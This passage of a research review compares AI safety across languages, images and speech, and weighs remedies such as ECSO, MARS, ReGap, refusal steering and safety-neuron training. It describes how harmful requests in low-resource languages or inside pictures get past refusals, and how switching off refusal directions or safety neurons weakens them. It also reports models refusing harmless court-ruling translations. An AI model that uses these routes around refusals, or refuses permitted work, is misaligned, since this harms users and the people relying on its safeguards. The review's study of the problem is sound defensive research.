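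The vocabulary reading fits the result well, but modal aphasia adds a risk that most unfamiliar words don't carry. A text model that doesn't know a word usually can't give a harmful answer that depends on it. Janus-Pro apparently could not connect the rare expression with feet in words, yet it could draw them, so it could carry out the request without the knowledge it needed to refuse. The closest parallel is low-resource languages in which models understand enough to help but seldom refuse.

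Researchers could test the two readings by asking the trained models in writing what the rare expression means. A model that answers correctly and still draws the picture has a problem other than vocabulary. They could also teach the models in text that the two expressions are synonyms. If the models then refused the rare expression as often as the ordinary one, the vocabulary reading would be right. The experiments by Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that written lessons might work inconsistently, although the lessons in those experiments covered facts about individual things, not synonyms.

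Neither reading explains why GPT-5's pictures were less safe than its text in UniSAFE, where the image requests described the harmful scenes in ordinary English. The problem Aerni and colleagues found matters more when developers use text to control what images a model can produce. For example, if they remove training images whose captions contain certain terms, similar images with other captions stay in the data, and the model can learn to draw what they show.

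### Changing only the language of the reply

Most language tests change the language of the request and the reply together. Shen and colleagues, for example, translated the prompts into each language and the replies back into English, so their GPT-4 results for Igbo combine the effects of reading and writing the language. The gap between text, image and speech outputs concerns only the reply. The closest language test would keep the request in English and change only the language of the answer.

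*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a test like this on ten models that could open web pages. Each English request asked for help with one of 296 harmful behaviours and gave the address of a page that would help with it. The researchers translated the page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and told the model to answer either in English or in the language of the page. They compared only cases in which the model opened the page under both instructions.

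Four commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time in English and 57.4% of the time in the other languages. Both rates are high partly because the models had just read a page that offered the help the user wanted. The table shows the change in percentage points when the models had to answer in the page's language.

| Models | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo and Swahili |
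|---|---|---|
| Four commercial models | +12.3 | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Two large open models | +12.5 | No change |
| Four small open models | No significant change | −13.3 |

The commercial models became less safe mainly in the two languages with more text online, the reverse of the usual pattern. The average for Igbo and Swahili obscures differences between models, because GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers in Swahili fell by 21.7 points while the other three models' rates rose. The small models' rates seem to have fallen mostly because the models failed to give usable answers. An AI judge classified only 18% of their harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili as refusals, and 79% as complaints about the language or unusable text.

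The commercial models' results in Chinese and Hindi are the best parallel to GPT-5's pictures. The models read the same English request whichever language they answered in, and 52% of the answers that became harmful in another language had been refusals in English. The form of the answer can therefore weaken refusals even when the model understands the request. Part of the increase may have occurred because copying a harmful passage from the page is easier than translating it into English.

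Translating the request raised the rate of harmful answers more than changing only the language of the reply, which added about 7 points. With the page in English, translating the request raised the commercial models' rate by 19 to 39 points, depending on the language, in cases where the model opened the page in both versions. Most of the replies also changed language, so this increase combines the effects of reading and writing in another language. More of the language gap probably comes from the request than from the answer, although the page's language differed between the two tests.

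The small open models answered in English 55% of the time when the request was in Chinese or Hindi, and 71% of the time when it was in Igbo or Swahili. For models like these, an ordinary language test gives little evidence about how safely they write in Igbo, because most of the answers are in English.

The language of the reply also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked open models to translate or summarise 100 disturbing passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, as the court's staff do. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of the requests for a French translation but 1.9% of those for a German one. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate ranged from 4.4% for English to 9.0% for Italian, and Qwen3 32B never refused.

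All four languages have plenty of training text, so a general shortage of data can't explain why Llama's results differ between French and German. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training that covers the languages unevenly, which is plausible but untested. The results show that the language of the answer can change how often a model refuses the same content, but not that Llama is safer in French, because the refusals here are errors.

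The models in both studies could always refuse in words. A model in a forced image mode may have the same kind of weakness, and it also has no way to refuse. To separate these two causes, researchers could give a unified model the same harmful image requests twice, once with the software forcing image mode and once with the model choosing between text and image. The difference would measure the effect of forcing the mode. Any harmful images the model still produced when it had a choice would better measure how poorly its refusals transfer.

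### Why speech should be closer to a language

A spoken reply consists of words, so speech should resemble a second language more than a picture does. If a system writes its answer as text and then reads it aloud, any refusal is already in the text, so there should be almost no safety gap between its text and speech unless it has special instructions for voice conversations, such as to keep answers short.

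A model that predicts speech tokens directly could have a larger safety gap. It can refuse at any moment, because a refusal is as easy to speak as any other sentence. But its safety training may have contained only written refusals, and speech tokens form a different vocabulary from text tokens. It would then be like a model that has seen few refusals in Yoruba, and the same remedy, adding examples, would be reasonable to try.

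The evidence tests this prediction only indirectly. In the study of distressed users, the words of a reply often stayed safe while the voice became softer and faster, as we would expect if the model's safety training governs the words but not the delivery. But the study compared the words of a reply with its sound, so it can't show whether a written answer to the same message would have been safer. A direct test would measure the output gap in a system that writes before it speaks and in one that speaks directly. If the gap were as large in the first system as in the second, this explanation would be wrong.

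Audio can also contain harm that a transcript leaves out, such as an imitation of a real person's voice. For requests like this, producing audio is more like producing an image than answering in another language, because writing the words first would not reveal the problem. A model might also be able to reproduce a voice that it couldn't describe.

### Different rules for pictures and words

A picture and a description of the same thing may deserve different rules, so some differences between media are not faults. A written account of a fatal accident can be ordinary news, while a realistic picture of the victims could be cruel to their families. A convincing image of a diploma can serve as a forgery, unlike a description of one, and written instructions for building a weapon are more dangerous than a drawing of the finished weapon. Lee and colleagues list image and text harms separately,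 drawing partly on existing safety policies. Such differences rarely justify a safety gap between languages, since translating an answer usually leaves its harm unchanged. Measuring the output gap fairly would mean judging each answer by the rules for its own medium.

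## Reusing English text safety: translation, text plans, steering and shared neurons

Collecting safety examples for every language and medium is expensive, so several methods aim to extend a model's existing English text safety to more requests. Some turn the request or the planned answer into text whose safety the model can already judge well. Others shift the model's activations while it processes the input, or retrain a small share of its weights.

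### Translating requests into English

The simplest remedy for the language gap is to translate the user's request into English, have the model answer or refuse in English, and translate the reply back. A version that takes less computation uses the translation only for a safety check, and the model answers the original request.

Earlier tests of the same requests in English and other languages give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. With a perfect translator, GPT-4's rate of harmful replies to Zulu requests in 2023 would have fallen from 53% to about 1%, its rate in English. Writing the answer in English might also help a little, since the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested gave somewhat fewer harmful answers in English even when only the language of the reply changed.

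By the same reasoning, translation would make some models less safe. Grok was safer in Bengali than in English, so translating Bengali requests into English would probably have led to more unsafe responses. A developer needs to know how safe the model is in English before adding a translator.

Real translators also make mistakes, probably mostly in the low-resource languages where the safety gap tends to be largest. The model is less likely to refuse a harmful request that becomes vague in translation, and English may have no word for a local slur. If the translator is itself a safety-trained language model, it may refuse to translate harmless text, as Llama 3.3 70B did with some passages from Swiss court rulings. The request would then never reach the model that was supposed to answer it.

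### Turning pictures into text

When a picture contains only writing, transcribing it is the closest counterpart to translation. The models Derner and Batistič tested were much less safe when requests in Czech, Slovenian and Valencian appeared as writing in a picture than when they were typed. Accurate transcription should therefore remove most of that gap.

Photographs are harder because someone has to decide which details to put into words. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a 2024 method, leaves that choice to the model. The model first answers the question about the picture, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it classifies the answer as harmful, it describes the picture in words and answers again from the description alone, so that its text safety training applies.

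D'Incà and colleagues tested ECSO on five newer models, as a comparison for their own method. When the models were asked to describe unsafe pictures, ECSO raised Molmo2's refusal rate from 0.2% to 37%, but changed the other four models' rates by 5 points or less. The researchers also used HADES, a set of harmful pictures, which they paired with questions that sound innocent by themselves. There, Molmo2's refusal rate rose from 17% to 73%, and no other model gained more than about 5 points. Refusal counts could understate ECSO's effect, because it is designed to produce safe answers, which need not be refusals, but a separate safety classifier showed much the same pattern on HADES.

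D'Incà and colleagues blame the self-check, in which the model reads its answer without the picture, so advice that is dangerous only because of what the picture shows looks harmless. ECSO can work only if the model detects that its first answer was harmful, and most of these models rarely did.

Because ECSO describes a picture in words only when the model suspects harm, it had little effect on ordinary questions. With ECSO, no model refused more than 0.5% of safe pictures, and scores on MMMU, a test of image understanding, did not change. Describing every picture in words would catch more harm but would also lose visual detail in ordinary questions.

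### Writing a plan before drawing

For image outputs, the counterpart is to have the model write a description of the picture before drawing it. The model can then refuse in words before it produces any image tokens, which a forced image mode prevents. A text safety check can also read the description and stop the process.

In *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, Wang and Huang (2026) reasoned that step-by-step planning can lead a unified model to consider safety and so suppress unsafe images.

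Modal aphasia limits how far developers could trust a text plan, because a model may draw a picture much more accurately than it describes it, as ChatGPT did with film posters. If a model's plans are as inaccurate as those descriptions, the text check approves a plan that doesn't match the picture. This matters less if the model draws only what the plan contains, but an image generator has to fill in whatever a plan leaves out. The model might also fail to recognize in text something it can draw, as with the rare expression for feet that Janus-Pro seldom refused.

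Plans would probably also cause some wrong refusals, because a plan for a war memorial or a surgical illustration contains words that a text check may associate with violence. To measure both effects, researchers could send the same harmful and harmless image requests to one unified model with and without a plan, then count the harmful pictures and the refusals of harmless requests.

### MARS: steering towards refusal after correcting for the medium

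Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse more in nearly any language or medium, but it also makes it refuse harmless requests. MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering) tries to increase refusals only for harmful requests. D'Incà and colleagues built it on their finding that pictures as a group shift a model towards refusal, whether or not the pictures are safe. MARS needs no additional training and no harmful pictures.

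They compute the refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, keeping only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted. When a request arrives, MARS takes its activation h at one chosen layer and subtracts what pictures have in common:

c = h − average activation for randomly coloured images

It then measures the position of c along the refusal direction d, which has a length of 1. If c · d is zero or negative, MARS leaves the request alone. If it is positive, MARS moves the activation towards refusal:

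h′ = h + s·d, where s = distance from c to the nearer of two text averages

The two averages are those of the refused harmful prompts and the accepted harmless ones, and MARS re-centres them in the same way. Limiting the step to this distance is meant to keep the activation within the region the model's ordinary activations occupy. D'Incà and colleagues write the step as a product of two terms, but it reduces to this.

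Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is (1, 0), the refused average is (6, 0) and the accepted average is (−6, 0). A request at (2, 3) is 5 units from the refused average, the nearer of the two, so MARS pushes it 5 units towards refusal. A request at (−1, 3) isn't moved. A request at (0.1, 3) is only just on the refusal side but gets a larger push, about 6.6 units, because its nearer average, still the refused one, is further away. The adaptive strength therefore doesn't make the push gentler for doubtful cases. In effect, MARS applies a yes-or-no cutoff at zero along d, so a harmless picture that lands slightly on the wrong side gets the full push.

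MARS also chooses the layer using only text, apart from the correction for pictures. A layer scores well if the refusal direction from one set of prompts resembles the direction from another set, if its activations for new prompts fall nearer to the correct average, and if harmless prompts lie well on the harmless side. MARS puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them and uses the layer with the highest total, which was between layers 22 and 26 in the five models. It applies the push while the model reads the request and generates the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

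The table shows results before and after MARS. The first two result columns give the share of pictures that a model refused to describe.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
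| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

MARS raised refusals of unsafe pictures by 25 to 68 points, but its side effects varied by model. InternVL refused about one safe picture in ten but kept its MMMU score. Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe pictures but lost a quarter of its MMMU score, a loss that counting refused pictures would have missed.

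The HADES results support the idea that MARS reuses text safety. The five models refused 77% to 97% of the time when the typed question was itself harmful, but only 17% to 65% of the time when an innocent question was asked about the same pictures. MARS raised the refusal rate for innocent questions above the rate for harmful ones in every model except Gemma 3, where it reached 59%, compared with 86% for harmful questions.

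D'Incà and colleagues count a reply as a refusal whenever it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which isn't always accurate. InternVL used such a phrase in 88.3% of its HADES replies, but the safety classifier judged only 79.8% of the replies safe. At least 8% of the replies therefore contained such a phrase but were judged unsafe, either because they also contained something harmful or because the classifier was wrong.

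Without any video data, MARS also increased how often models refused questions about unsafe videos. The refusal rate rose from 29% to 88% for Qwen3-VL and from 26% to 78% for Qwen3.5, but only from 5% to 12% for InternVL. By contrast, two kinds of safety training on images made Qwen2.5-Omni-3B less safe with video.

Each part of MARS is necessary, at least for some models. Without the re-centring step, Molmo2 refused 99% of safe pictures. With steering at every layer instead of one, Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe pictures, and InternVL's score on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%. For the correction, an average over 8 coloured images worked nearly as well as one over 128.

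None of this has a direct counterpart for languages yet. Wang et al. and Ivanova added the English refusal direction to every request, which cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, but they did not first correct for what Bashkir requests have in common. Average activations over neutral Bashkir sentences could serve the same purpose as the coloured images. This re-centring would help only if the model already distinguishes harmful from harmless Bashkir requests and a constant shift is hiding the difference. It would not help if the model doesn't understand the requests.

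In MARS's tests, LLaVA 1.5, an older model, refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, so its refusal direction came from very few examples. MARS still raised the model's refusals of unsafe pictures by 28 points. Even a weak refusal signal can therefore be useful, although LLaVA's problem was weak safety training rather than poor comprehension.

### ReGap: subtracting the drift

ReGap, by Guo and colleagues, subtracts drift from the model's activations instead of pushing them towards refusal. Drift is the shift that a picture or recording causes in the activations compared with the same request in text. A large correction damages the model's ability to understand images and sound, so ReGap first estimates whether a request is harmful and then chooses how much to subtract.

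The model reads each request twice before answering, stopping partway through its layers. It reads the request once unchanged and once with a small amount of drift subtracted. ReGap then compares the position along the refusal direction r in the two readings:

S = (position with the small correction − original position) / length of r

If S is above a threshold, the request is probably harmful and ReGap uses the stronger of two corrections. Otherwise it uses the weaker one. The model then processes the request a third time, with the chosen correction applied at every layer, and answers without further intervention.

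All nine published thresholds are below zero, and between 97% and 100% of harmless requests fell below them, so the small correction must move nearly all harmless requests away from refusal. A request that moves away from refusal still counts as harmful if it moves by less than the threshold's absolute value.

Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in several media, followed by the score on MMMU-Pro. The middle column gives the results when the refusal direction is added to every request.

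| Model | No defence | Refusal direction added | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7% / 25.0% | 3.3% / 9.2% | 20.8% / 25.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.1% / 43.4% | 19.0% / 16.2% | 27.8% / 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.5% / 50.0% | 25.5% / 25.6% | 27.5% / 50.6% |

Adding the refusal direction made the models safer than ReGap did, but it greatly reduced their benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-Omni then scored 9.2% on MMMU-Pro, which is about what guessing would give because the questions have up to ten options. ReGap preserved the scores and reduced the number of successful attacks by half to two thirds.

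The drift estimate came from other requests in the same benchmark, so two outside test sets are a better check. On MM-SafetyBench, which uses pictures, ReGap lowered the attack success rate from 76.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 58.1% to 36.3% for Qwen3-Omni, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% for MiniCPM-o. All three models also improved on a set of spoken requests. Both test sets count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so the models could not have improved by producing nonsense.

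The published settings for MiniCPM-o list the stronger correction as 0.00 for audio combined with text, which would leave almost every harmful request unchanged. Yet the attack success rate for that combination fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. One of the figures may be a misprint, but the settings as published can't explain the result.

Guo and colleagues measure ReGap's side effects with ordinary exam questions. None of these tests includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they acknowledge that the method might correct such requests too strongly. They also say that ReGap needs more testing across languages. A version of ReGap for languages would estimate the drift from pairs of English and Bashkir requests and subtract it.

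Guo and colleagues also tested ShiftDC, an earlier method that combines captioning with steering. It compares the activations for a picture or recording with those for a text version, writing a caption if necessary, and removes only the part of the difference that lies along the refusal direction. ReGap leaves that part unchanged. ShiftDC lowered the average attack success rate to between 29% and 47%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's score on an audio exam fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. Removing a real difference between media can evidently break a model if the correction pushes activations to values they would never normally take.

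### Where steering does not work

MARS and ReGap both change layers of the language model. To test whether the location matters, Han and colleagues computed refusal directions at several places in models that accept images or audio, then removed them. In the part that processes text, this made the models much less likely to refuse. It had little effect in the image and audio encoders, the layers that connect them to the language model, or the layers that merge the media. In the image encoder and the connecting layers, the computed direction affected refusal no more than a typical random direction did.

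The results suggest that steering should act on the language model, whatever the medium of the request. But the experiments tested only one way of finding a direction, and Han and colleagues note that other methods might find a usable signal in the encoders. The experiments also weakened refusals instead of strengthening them. Adding a signal could in principle help even in places where removing one has no effect.

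The same study includes a rare test of steering on outputs. SD-Turbo is an image generator built on a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture in stages, processes it and enlarges it again. Han and colleagues computed a direction for a harmful concept by contrasting prompts for it with neutral prompts. When they removed the direction from the shrinking stages, the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged as harmful fell from 79% to 0%. Removing it from the middle of the network had no effect. They found the same difference between stages in AudioLDM, which generates sound.

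This is good evidence that a generator can have a direction for harmful content that developers can remove, but the method doesn't reuse text safety, because the direction came from the generator itself and SD-Turbo has no language model that learned to refuse. The method also leaves the harmful element out of the picture, whereas a refusal tells the user that the system has declined. Developers would need to measure its effect on harmless prompts separately.

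MARS or ReGap could meet a different obstacle in a unified model, because both make a written refusal more likely, and the model can't write one if the software has already put it into image mode. Pushing its activations towards refusal could then produce a harmless picture, a garbled one or the same harmful picture. In a system with an attached diffusion component, the push would affect the picture only if it changed the internal output that guides the drawing. None of the steering studies tested either case.

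### Training the neurons that languages share

Steering does not change a model's weights. A related method retrains only the neurons involved in English safety, in the hope that the model will use them more in other languages. *One Anchor for All* applied this method to neurons that also respond to risky pictures, and two other studies from 2026 focus on languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. For each language they ranked the neurons on 802 harmful requests with refusals and on 1,000 ordinary requests. The safety neurons are those in the top 3% of a layer for the harmful requests but not for the ordinary ones. The shared safety neurons of a language are the ones it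 has in common with English:

shared(Swahili) = safety neurons(Swahili) ∩ safety neurons(English)

Switching off all of a language's safety neurons in Llama 3.1 8B raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench from 30% to 67%. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed it by about 1 percentage point. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the average for non-English languages from 34% to 41%.

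The shared neurons matter, since random ones had no such effect, but the rise of 6 points is small next to the 37 points for all the safety neurons. Most of what keeps Llama safe in other languages therefore seems to lie in neurons that those languages do not share with English, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the shared neurons as a critical bottleneck is too strong. The two averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

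Their training method updates only the English safety neurons, fewer than 0.6% of the model's weights:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for weights in English safety neurons and 0 for all other weights. The training examples are the same 802 harmful requests and refusals, in English and in translation. Training on a Swahili request can therefore reduce the error only by adjusting neurons that already help with refusals in English. The method reuses existing safety neurons but still needs translated examples.

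Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that single neurons are too small a unit and look for connections between them. They start with neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, where *One Anchor for All* also searched, and score each by how much it contributes to a refusal. They then link neurons in neighbouring layers in two ways.

Miao and colleagues make the first link if two neurons tend to be active on the same harmful requests. Suppose each neuron is active on half of the requests. If they were independent, both would be active on 25% of them. If both are active on 45%, the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation for yes-or-no data, is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.8. Miao and colleagues keep the pair only if the correlation is clearly stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

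The other link is causal. The researchers replace one neuron's activation with its average over harmless requests and check whether this changes the next neuron more than doing the same to random neurons does. The linked neurons form a language's safety pathways, and the pathways that also appear in English are its shared pathways.

Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench from 33% to 92%. Disabling all of a language's safety pathways, which include the shared ones, raised it only to 83%. One possible reason the smaller intervention did more damage is that disabling more of the model made some replies useless, and a useless reply doesn't count as harmful. Disabling random pathways of the same size hardly changed the rate, which shows that the shared pathways are important.

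Their training method uses English as the anchor and updates less than 1% of the weights, chosen from the safety pathways. Miao and colleagues also tested Zhang and colleagues' method on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies to MultiJail prompts.

| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
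| Ordinary DPO | 2.2 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| English safety neurons | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Safety pathways | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The neuron method cut the gap between Swahili and English from 12 points to 4, and the pathway method cut it to under 2. Both did far better than ordinary DPO. The difference between the two methods is small, however. In Swahili it was 2.5 points, or 8 of MultiJail's 315 prompts, and in Bengali there was no difference. Gemma 2 was also fairly safe to begin with, and a model with a larger gap would be a harder test.

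Attack success rate doesn't measure whether a model has become overcautious. Miao and colleagues say their training largely preserves general abilities, but a model can keep those abilities and still refuse a harmless question about poisons. Gemma 3 refused more harmless questions about pictures after Shi and colleagues trained its anchor neurons.

Either method would be awkward to extend to image outputs. Miao and colleagues' scores depend on tracing a refusal back through the model, and a model in a forced image mode never refuses. Zhang and colleagues' scores need only the change in the model's output, so researchers could calculate them for image requests and check whether the neurons that matter for harmful image requests overlap with those that matter for text refusals.

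### Safety classifiers and image filters

A classifier runs outside the model. It checks the request, the reply or both, and blocks what it labels harmful, so it can protect people even if the model never learned to refuse. To cover many languages, developers can train a classifier on them or translate the text into English and use an English classifier. For image outputs, the usual counterpart is a filter that checks the finished picture.

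Classifiers tend to share the language gap they are supposed to close. The toxicity classifier that Li and colleagues used doesn't support Zulu or Hausa, two of the languages in which models have failed most often. Many classifiers are themselves language models. Han and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, depends on a direction similar to the refusal direction and missed far more harmful requests without it. If that direction separates harmful from harmless requests poorly in Bashkir, a classifier that relies on it could have the same weakness.

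Another problem is that text classifiers can't read pictures. D'Incà and colleagues used a text-only version of Llama Guard, so they had to give it the harmful prompt in place of each picture. SASA, another method in their comparison, avoids this by training a classifier on the model's internal activations, using examples with pictures, and replacing flagged answers with a fixed refusal. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90% of unsafe pictures but also 71% of safe ones, while Qwen3-VL refused only 20% of unsafe pictures and 2.5% of safe ones. On HADES, which is closer to SASA's training data, refusal rates were 91% to 100%. Like safety training, a trained classifier can work very well on familiar material and still be unreliable elsewhere.

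A typed English request for a harmful picture should be easier to check, because an English text classifier can process it without translation. Of the ways to reuse text safety for image outputs, this probably takes the least work. It would miss harmlessly worded requests that produce harmful pictures, so a filter on the picture would still be necessary.

Image filters have to make judgements that text classifiers don't, because a picture may need different rules from a text about the same thing. The judges in Uni-SafeBench were in effect image filters. The larger one rated about twice as many pictures harmful as the smaller one, although the two nearly agreed on text. The human labels were closer to the smaller judge's, so a filter based on the larger one would probably block many acceptable pictures.

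Commercial services already appear to use such filters, since every refusal of an image request to GPT-5 and Gemini in UniSAFE came from the surrounding service. Outsiders can't tell how many harmful or harmless pictures the filters block.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table sets each remedy against languages, input media and output media. "Untested" marks a combination that none of the studies above measured.

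| Remedy | Languages | Input media | Output media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting to text that the model judges well | Indirect evidence: most models are safer when the same request is in English | ECSO helped one model of five greatly and the others little | Wang and Huang expect written plans to suppress unsafe images; effect on harmless requests untested |
| Adding the refusal direction to every request | Compliance fell sharply, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir | Attack success fell sharply, but exam scores collapsed | Untested |
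| MARS | Untested | Refusals of unsafe pictures rose by 25 to 68 points; models refused 0.6% to 10% of safe ones | Untested |
| ReGap | Untested | Average attack success fell from 65.7% to 20.8% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 54.5% to 27.5% in Qwen3-Omni | Untested |
| Removing a harmful concept from a generator | Untested | Untested | Harmful pictures from SD-Turbo fell from 79% to 0%; text safety not reused |
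| Training shared neurons or pathways | Average harmful rate in Gemma 2 fell from 12.3% to 3.3% or 2.3% | Anchor neurons cut Qwen3-VL's rate for image risks from 30.7% to 10.0% | Untested |
| Safety classifiers and filters | Untested as a remedy; some classifiers don't cover low-resource languages | SASA caught 20% to 90% of unsafe pictures and blocked 2.5% to 71% of safe ones | Commercial services seem to use them; separate effect untested |
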